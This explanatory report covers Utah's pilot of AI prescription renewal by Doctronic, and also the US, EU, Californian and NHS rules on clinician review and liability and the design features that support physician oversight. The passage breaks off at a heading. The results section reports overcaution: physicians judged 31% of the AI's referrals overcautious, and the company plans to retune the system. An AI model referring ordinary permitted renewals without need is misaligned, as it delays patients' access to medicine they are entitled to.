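Lisinopril is on the list of drugs the software can renew. Suppose the 74-year-old woman taking 10 milligrams a day lives in a small Utah town and is about to run out. She opens a free account, verifies her identity through an outside service, and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

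Otherwise the chatbot asks her how she takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in her health and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the treatment guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as AI-generated. If they don't, it refers her to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can refer the renewal back to one.

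The AI can't double her dose, as the system in the earlier example proposed, but renewing the same dose could also be a mistake. If lisinopril is making her dizzy when she stands, another 90 days of it leaves her at risk of a second fall. She may mention the dizziness when the chatbot asks about side effects. If she blames the first fall on her knee instead, the AI can't find the dizziness in her Surescripts records, which show the drugs she has collected but not what she told her doctor last month.

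### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Escalated cases, plus 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, therefore, physicians see most patients' renewal requests only when the AI escalates them, and they review a small share of the other renewals afterwards. If ten of 1,000 renewals were wrong, even a random 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing all ten.

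Accounts of the programme differ on what the 250 counts. Nonalgorithmic describes it as the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. The agreement refers to "the first 250 patients" and does not mention groups, so it counts patients overall. The list has nine groups, so under Nonalgorithmic's reading physicians would approve up to 2,250 requests in advance. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may since have adopted a stricter count.

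The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety", as well as reach 250 patients, before phase one ends. The agreement names several measures of this, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

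Phase one is probably still running. The latest published account, from Fierce Healthcare, reported that it was still running seven months into the programme. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* says that companies should publicly disclose the current phase and the date of any change, and no announcement of phase two appears to have followed.

### What a clean run would prove

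Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5%, the conventional cut-off, gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean run. It is approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases without a serious error | True rate could still be | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals |
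|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Even if the first two phases produce no serious errors, the true rate could therefore still be about one in 400 renewals. Rarer harms would probably not show up. If renewals seriously injure one patient in 10,000, there is an 88% chance that none of the first 1,250 patients is injured.

The limit of 0.24% is also an average over all the drugs, and the dangerous drugs may be a small part of the total. If 50 of the 1,250 patients take a blood thinner, finding no serious errors among those 50 is still compatible with a serious error rate of about 6%.

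The calculation assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. If they missed 65% of them, the minimum in Biro's simulation with planted errors, 250 clean reviews would be compatible with a true rate of

1.2% ÷ 0.35 = 3.4%.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the software that was reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians found some of its referrals overcautious. This could spare patients needless delay. But the tuned version would approve cases that the earlier version had referred to a physician, and the earlier reviews would not show how well the new version handles them.

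### Results so far

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed a blood test, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases and wanted more information in the rest. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

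Doctronic's figure of 97% agreement uses a looser standard. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and Fierce Healthcare explains that 97% is the share of recommended renewals that either of them found appropriate. The figure also leaves out the referrals. If they are included and only the first physician's opinion counts, the physician and the AI agreed in

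0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

or 85% of cases. Part of that agreement is easy to achieve. If an overcautious referral is one where the physician would simply have renewed, physicians favoured renewal in about 74% of all cases, so software that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time.

The second reviews suggest that many of the first physicians' objections had merit. The second physician shared about a third of them (3 of the 9 percentage points), compared with the roughly 9% expected if physicians had objected to 9% of renewals at random. Knowing about the first objection may have influenced the second physician, however.

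Both physicians judged a renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on lisinopril doesn't mention her dizziness, the AI and both physicians could approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The agreement rate measures how often physicians reach the AI's decision from the same facts, but not how often an important fact was missing.

The most recent figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. A physician had to authorise every renewal at least until the summer, so the renewals the AI "completed" before then still involved a physician.

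This is about a quarter of requests, far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the first five months. Many requests probably ended before the AI made a decision, perhaps because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up on the identity check. If so, the software is helping fewer than 72% of the people who turn to it.

In the same data, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. If physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, that is 2.2% (plausible range 1.2 to 3.7%), close to the 3% that neither physician approved in the earlier results. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, which is compatible with this finding because physicians could stop all 13 renewals before they reached a pharmacy. At the same rate in phase two, about 22 such renewals per 1,000 would reach pharmacies before a physician reviewed them.

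Not all 22 would harm someone. About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no disagreement so far had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, but Doctronic had supplied those ratings.

The absence of reported adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report only those it becomes aware of. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, researchers telephoned patients to ask about adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state.

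### The medical board and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

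The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They invited the board to review the data with them, and the AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

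The reply reasonably defends phase one, but the board objected to renewal without a physician, which phase one doesn't involve. If the programme is safe today because physicians approve renewals, its safety can't justify removing that approval later. That would require evidence that the AI does well enough alone.

### Whether the AI should see the health record

On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up a more specific complaint, that Doctronic works without the patient's health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered three options. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the record or the patient agreed to a free video visit with a clinician. Under the second, which the office chose, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps, and patients could decline and give a reason. The third was to change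 nothing.

Its main argument was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests with little review of each, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never treated. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber. The strict option would also make access harder for people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults, according to the memo.

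The memo concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because pharmacists and emergency physicians meet the patient and because a record is most useful in long-term treatment. It notes that blood pressure readings in the record can show that a drug has lowered the pressure too far, which is the kind of evidence missing in the lisinopril example.

The office thought the list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the strict option would add little safety. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin, the memo's own example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use.

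The office then proposed new safeguards for some of the riskier drugs. For example, Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. For several drugs, the office was therefore asking for part of the record it had just decided not to require. Requiring the record only for those drugs would fit the memo's evidence better than a recommendation that any patient can decline.

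### Critics in the medical journals

In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues pointed out that neither the state nor the company had published anything showing that the system could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The chatbot does ask patients about blood tests, but they may not know that a test was due or what it found.

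In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, a *Health Affairs Forefront* article, Bressman (2026) objects to how the state approved the programme. He complains that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy first while promising to study performance later. The Utah agreement partly fits this, since the benchmarks came from Doctronic's own proposal. But the state required physicians to approve the first renewals, so the company doesn't wait until the AI acts alone to study its performance. Bressman would prefer a licence for medical AI, with national standards that a system must meet before it treats patients. He also questions whether a state can permit this without federal approval, which the next section covers.

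The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, told the board in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wanted to know whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and urged the board to oppose renewals without a physician until independent evidence supports them. It also warned of automation bias. If reviewers approve a renewal partly because the AI recommended it, phase one makes the AI look safer than it is. Recording some physicians' decisions before they see the AI's recommendation, as Chanda and colleagues did, would avoid this.

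### The case for access

Doctronic's proposal to the state reports a shortage of primary care physicians in all or part of every Utah county but five. A new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. If her tablets run out in the meantime, going without them is dangerous too. For many patients, a 30-day renewal based on incomplete information would be safer than a month of untreated high blood pressure.

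The potential benefit is large, at least on paper. The state and the company both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription, including its cost. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be

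125,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 375

deaths a year. An AI renewal can't help people who can't afford the drug, and Pavelle has an interest in a high figure. Still, if easier renewal prevented one in twenty of these deaths, it would save about 19 lives a year, which could outweigh a fair number of errors.

So far nobody has shown that Utah's programme prevents patients from going without their medicine. According to the state's programme page, there is no robust evidence of benefit yet because most measures of it are due in later phases. The agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group, so even good results may not show whether patients would have got their medicine some other way.

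The most easily overlooked drawback of AI renewal is that patients may miss check-ups. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up. The woman on lisinopril might have complained about travelling for a renewal, but someone could have measured her standing blood pressure at that visit. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician, but doesn't give a number.

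Whether a patient benefits therefore depends on what they would have done without the service. Someone with no doctor and three tablets left gains a lot, whereas someone who uses it to put off a check-up may be worse off. The reasons patients give for declining to share their records could help to distinguish these groups, if the state publishes them.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Patients have fewer ways to hold someone to account if Doctronic renews the wrong drug than if a physician does. They can complain to a licensing board about the physician, who usually has malpractice insurance.

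The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring the system, and anyone harmed can still seek a legal remedy. But the state promises not to take disciplinary action over the renewals if Doctronic keeps to the terms. This protection extends to a clinician who is named as the prescriber, relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. Once phase one ends, a physician could be named on a renewal they had never seen, and the licensing division would have agreed not to discipline them for it.

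Doctronic's terms of service would also be an obstacle to a patient who sued. When the AI office reviewed them for the May memo, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the limit would be $200 for almost everyone. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published on 31 August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but it would be of little use to a patient whose claim the terms prevented.

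It could also be difficult to prove what went wrong. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision, so the evidence should exist. But a patient who wanted to show that the chatbot never asked about falls might have to get the log from the company she was suing.

### Utah's later programmes

In October 2026 Utah announced further trials, covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that this round has outside evaluators, which the Doctronic agreement lacked. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health,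 have joined.

The acne programme goes further than Doctronic's in letting the AI issue a patient's first prescription. According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), a doctor must still review every case. A first prescription depends on a diagnosis, and the AI can't rely on an earlier clinician's choice of drug.

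## Laws that require a clinician's review, and who is liable

Utah's agreement requires a physician's prior approval at first but allows the software to work without it later. Most other rules on medical AI rely permanently on a clinician's review. Some also waive another protection, such as government clearance or a notice to the patient, when a clinician can check the output. If a mistake still reaches the patient, that clinician is usually the first person the patient can sue.

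### When software escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that includes much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads the exemption. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four conditions:

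1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments that measure the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

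An AI stethoscope fails the first condition because it analyses heart sounds. A program that suggests more lisinopril after a few high blood-pressure readings could meet all four if it showed the physician its reasons. If it sent the order to the pharmacy itself, it would fail the third.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. A warning that the program had not processed the free-text notes could have helped the woman who fell in her kitchen, because her physician would have known to look there.

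The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to keep urgent decisions outside the exemption, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Physicians may also lack time to review decisions that aren't urgent, for example when they have sixty routine orders to approve and ten seconds for each. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to let physicians do, so a program can qualify even if most physicians never open its explanations.

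The FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Its 2022 guidance kept such software outside the exemption because people would tend to defer to it, as the law professor Nicholson Price (2024) explains in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against this software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. This spares physicians some unnecessary lists of options. But a list can also prompt a physician to consider an option the software ranked second, and the physicians who read a draft about stomach viruses needed that prompt.

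### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a clinic, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In medicine, the high-risk category generally includes software that guides diagnosis or treatment.

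None of these duties applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation published in July 2026 moved the start date for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles.

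Even after 2028, some clinics may use software that doesn't comply. Cooley explains that a maker can keep selling a model without meeting the new duties if it was lawfully on the market by the start date and its design stays materially the same. The amendment also weakened a duty that was already in force, so companies that make or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. Instead, the European Commission and member states are to help companies improve that understanding.

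### Review in place of a warning

California's AB 3030 gives clinics a more direct incentive to have a clinician review AI-written messages. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 3030* (2024), clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025).

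The exemption gives clinics a reason to have somebody read the drafts. It is also fair to a physician who has checked a message carefully, since a disclaimer might make the patient distrust sound advice. But the law sets no standard for the review. If the physicians in Biro's simulation had been answering real patients in California, a parent whose child had ketoacidosis could have received the advice about stomach viruses, with no sign that AI had drafted it.

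### NHS England's guidance on scribes

In England, the user has to check every note an AI scribe produces. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users approve the output before anyone acts on it. NHS England's companion document, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, makes the user accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and asks for the check to happen "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review".

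The companion document also suggests a line for letters, telling the patient that a scribe helped write the letter and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. California could have required the same instead of letting the review replace the notice.

Like the FDA, NHS England links regulation to how easily a user can check the output. A product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, because a qualified user can easily verify the text. A product that summarises the conversation probably is one, and NHS England's supplier registry requires at least Class 1 registration, the lowest level. Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete, so GPs still have to do much of the work of finding errors.

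Once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deleting them protects privacy, but if a patient later says she mentioned a fall that isn't in the summary, nobody can check whether the scribe left it out.

GPs who choose their own AI scribe may take on extra risk. According to a summary by SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, a June 2025 NHS England notice made the organisation or individual clinician using a non-compliant product liable for it. Many of the GPs surveyed by Derksen and colleagues had chosen their own scribe.

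### A bill to let AI prescribe

In the US Congress, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona has proposed H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, which would allow AI to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, the AI would need both authorisation under state law and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA.

Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and was still there in July 2026. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Your LMM Pharmacy* (2025), a commentary on the sponsor's own website, advised readers not to count on the bill passing and noted that he had introduced a similar one in 2023.

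The bill bears on Bressman's question about whether Utah can let AI renew prescriptions without federal approval. Federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, and Congress has not said that software can be one. The FDA's exemption for decision support does not apply, because it covers only software that advises professionals. But the FDA can choose not to enforce its device rules, and Utah's agreement allows a clinician to be named as the prescriber, so the legal position is unclear.

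The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that software should assist physicians. Its policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for the system's failures, and must accept that liability and insure against it. Under that policy, the developer of an AI that prescribed on its own would be liable for a wrong dose. H.R. 238 would allow software to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe, but that change alone would not give an injured patient anyone to sue.

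California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed professionals, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Health facilities must also take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use decision support. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill's July version lists exceptions for reminders and other communication that requires no professional judgement. Utah plans to let AI renew prescriptions alone, but a Californian clinic presumably couldn't.

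### A wrong dose with a physician's signature

Suppose a woman takes 15 milligrams of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. An AI system drafts her next prescription as 15 milligrams a day. Her physician signs it, the pharmacy dispenses it, and two weeks later she is in hospital because the drug has damaged her bone marrow.

She would probably sue the physician first. In general, she would have to show that the physician's care fell below the legal standard and that this caused her injury. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of another bill, AB 2575, describes the standard as the skill, knowledge and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances. A careful physician knows that patients with arthritis take methotrexate weekly, so the signature would be hard to defend. But if the dose had been wrong only because of a kidney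 test result that no one had yet received, a careful physician might also have signed.

If a patient is harmed, her physician's employer may also have to pay. In the United States, employers are usually liable for the negligence of physicians they employ. She could sue the clinic for its own conduct too, for instance if it bought the software without testing it or left physicians too little time to check prescriptions. In England, NHS England warns that a provider's duty to its patient may be non-delegable, meaning the provider remains responsible even if a supplier caused the error. The provider can then try to recover the money from the supplier. NHS England calls this area "largely uncharted", with little case law.

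The developer may be liable if its software was defective or it failed to warn of a known problem. In California, developers can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. But a developer can still argue that the physician's failure to correct the dose was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the software and the injury.

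AB 2575 would have removed the superseding-cause defence for developers and for the clinics that chose or deployed the software. It would not have protected the physician from a claim, because defendants could still have presented evidence of other people's fault. Suppose the patient's losses came to $1 million and a jury put 50% of the fault on the physician, 20% on the clinic and 30% on the developer. Under the bill, the developer could have owed $300,000. Without the bill, it would owe nothing if the defence succeeded.

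National Nurses United supported the bill, arguing that developers should not be able to scapegoat the worker who used the tool. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed it. A coalition of opponents complained of unworkable disclosure requirements and "perverse liability incentives". The medical association may have opposed the bill partly because the disclosure duties would have applied to physicians' own offices.

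Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing workers solely for overriding or following AI, and complaints would have gone to the state's Labor Commissioner. Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom objected to making the commissioner decide clinical questions, and that he did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message. AB 1979 requires clinics to preserve the physician's judgement, but physicians who override the software don't have the specific protection that AB 2575 would have given them.

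### How following or overriding AI changes the case

A physician who follows wrong advice can point out that the software supported the decision, but this helps only if a careful physician could also have been misled. If the physician rejected correct advice, the log shows that they received the warning and ignored it. They would then need a reason that made sense at the time, preferably written in the record.

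*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes how this might affect a specialist examining a patient's thyroid. She thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. An unnecessary biopsy is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer, so she has a legal reason to accept the flag even though she doubts it.

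Experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

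In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had spotted the abnormality than when there was no AI. This effect was weaker when they were told how often the AI raised false alarms. A physician who had dismissed a flag from the dementia tool in the earlier example would therefore want the jury to know that four in five of its flags are false alarms.

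Participants in such studies read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The experiments can't be used to predict a verdict, but a physician deciding whether to override software doesn't know how a trial would go either, and may well act on the same impression the participants formed.

### Whether the rules blame the wrong person

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that review requirements shift responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output. They say this assumes that clinicians who already lack time can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. The experiments with planted errors support this objection, since most of the physicians in Biro's study missed each error even though reviewing drafts was their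 only task.

Price argues that the physician reviewing an AI's output may be tired or lack the training to spot a particular error, though regulators tend to imagine a well-trained physician with enough time. He adds that AI may be most valuable where experts are scarcest. A rule that requires expert review could keep the software out of a remote clinic, or the clinic could comply by getting a signature from someone who can't judge the output.

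Price describes research by Lakkaraju and Farronato in which physicians received explanations of an algorithm's recommendations. Physicians who got a lot of accurate information did better than the algorithm alone. Those who got only a little information, or a lot that was only partly accurate, did worse. Software could therefore provide the explanation that the FDA recommends and still make its users' decisions worse if the explanation is not accurate enough.

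The criticism applies to some rules more than others. To make a real check, a clinician needs information, time, skill and the power to change the outcome, and the rules differ in how much of this they require anyone to provide.

| Rule | Information | Time | Skill | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Developer explains the basis for the advice | Urgent decisions excluded | Explanation suited to the intended user | Clinician makes the decision |
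| EU AI Act, once in force | Maker helps users interpret the output | No specific requirement | Clinic assigns competent, trained people | Users can override or stop the system |
| California's AB 3030 | None | None | Licence or certificate | None |
| California's AB 1979 | None | None | Licence | Clinic takes reasonable steps to preserve judgement |
| NHS England guidance | Supplier provides evidence on accuracy | Enough for a meaningful review | Clinic trains users | User corrects the note before it enters the record |

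NHS England's guidance comes closest to covering all four, but it doesn't give GPs extra time. The criticism applies most to AB 3030, because it removes a warning to the patient if there is a review, and that review may be very brief.

Defenders of review requirements reply that a named, licensed person gives an injured patient the clearest way to seek redress. The woman who took methotrexate every day knows who signed her prescription, and she can complain to a licensing board as well as sue. A claim against the developer could meet the same obstacles as one against Doctronic, and she might also have to prove that the software was defective.

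This is a good reason to keep someone responsible to the patient, but it doesn't mean that person should bear the whole cost. Under the arrangement NHS England describes, the patient can claim from the provider, which can then pursue the supplier. The patient doesn't have to work out whose software failed, and the supplier still has a financial reason to prevent errors. For this to work, the contract has to assign liability clearly and the supplier needs enough insurance. A small practice may be unable to negotiate such terms. A contract also can't transfer a disciplinary finding, so a physician could still lose her licence over an error she had ten seconds to catch.

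## Design features that make physician oversight work

Even when a law requires a physician's signature, the design of the tool determines what she sees before she signs and what happens if she does nothing. The table compares the main tools discussed so far.

| Tool | Who acts first | When a human looks | What the human can see | If nobody responds | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
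| AI scribe | AI drafts the note | Before signing | Draft, own memory, sometimes the transcript | Note stays unsigned | A later clinician or the patient notices |
| Message drafter | AI drafts the reply | Before sending | Patient's message, draft, record | Patient waits | Patient writes again or gets worse |
| Dementia flag | AI scores the record | After a flag | Reasons for the score, the patient | No assessment | Someone diagnoses the patient later |
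| AI Consult | Clinician writes the plan | During the visit | The patient, own notes, the alert | Clinician's plan stands | Researchers review records and phone patients |
| g-AMIE | AI interviews the patient | Before the message goes out | Transcript, note, draft message | Patient gets no plan | Independent raters, so far |
| Utah, phase one | AI recommends renewal | Before the pharmacy | Chatbot's answers, prescription data | Patient waits | Physicians disagree with the AI |
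| Utah, phase three | AI renews | Afterwards, for 5–10% | The same | Renewal goes ahead | Sample, pharmacist or patient |

With the scribe, the dementia flag and AI Consult, a clinician meets the patient and can notice something the software missed. Reviewers of g-AMIE's cases and Utah's renewals depend on what the software collected, so they need a quick way to ask the patient a question. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that g-AMIE's reviewers might have made different decisions if they had been able to do this.

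The tools also differ in what happens when nobody responds. An unsigned note or unsent message causes delay, but no AI error takes effect. In Utah's third phase, the renewal goes ahead without a response.

Hardly any of the tools would reveal an error that the reviewer had approved, so someone else has to come across it later. Only Utah's plan includes regular checks of decisions already in effect. In the other cases, researchers did most of the checking. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* argues that meaningful oversight depends on what a reviewer is equipped to know and do, not on keeping a step where a human decides.

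Clinics have tested few of the features that might help. The best clinical evidence comes from the Vanderbilt trial, which compared interrupting alerts with silent ones, and from Penda's clinics, where officers left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching. Nearly all the evidence on the features below comes from written cases, simulations or other kinds of work.

### Links from the note to the transcript

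Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes how a physician can check a draft note in a commercial scribe. When she highlights words in the note, the scribe highlights the matching passage in the transcript, and she can play the recording. If the draft includes an instruction to start aspirin, she can hear whether she gave it.

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested similar links on 21 people, mostly members of a hospital's patient and family council. Participants answered questions about medical notes with the help of AI summaries, some of which contained errors. When a question concerned an error in the summary, 70% of answers were correct with the links and 12.5% without them. The questions directed readers to the errors, so a physician skimming one draft after another would probably benefit less.

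Physicians may not open the links from an AI summary to its source notes. In a laboratory study by Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about patients with heart failure. When they had an AI summary with these links, they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of questions. Their accuracy did not suffer, but they saved no significant time, taking 9.5 minutes per patient instead of 10.3.

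Thorough checking is slow even with links. In a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that pairing text with charts helped physicians locate information but did not shorten the review, because they still had to verify everything. Links can also be wrong. Experts checked 159 links for Kambhamettu and colleagues and found that 12 were incorrect and 18 didn't quite match the meaning of the source.

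Links from source passages to the summary might reveal omissions, which ordinary links from the summary to its source can't. In the *Traceable Text* prototype, readers can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers, leaving the omitted passages unmarked. A physician could scan the unmarked passages for a missing detail, such as a fall in the kitchen, although she would have to read past a lot of small talk. The study did not test whether readers find omissions this way.

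### Recording the physician's view first

Physicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Software can enforce this order by hiding its answer until they have entered their own. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, readers of medical images over-rely on computer marks more when the marks appear at the start than when they appear after the reader's initial decision.

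*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised trial with 70 US physicians to compare showing them an AI's opinion on written cases before or after they gave their own. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

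This result is weaker evidence against recording the physician's view first than it appears. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, so agreeing with it was usually a good strategy. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the AI is wrong.

In the trial, physicians pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its analysis, which was meant to be independent, had shifted towards theirs. To give a real second opinion, the software should complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

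Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they went before the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. AI Consult uses this order in real clinics, but no trial there has compared it with the reverse.

### Showing uncertainty

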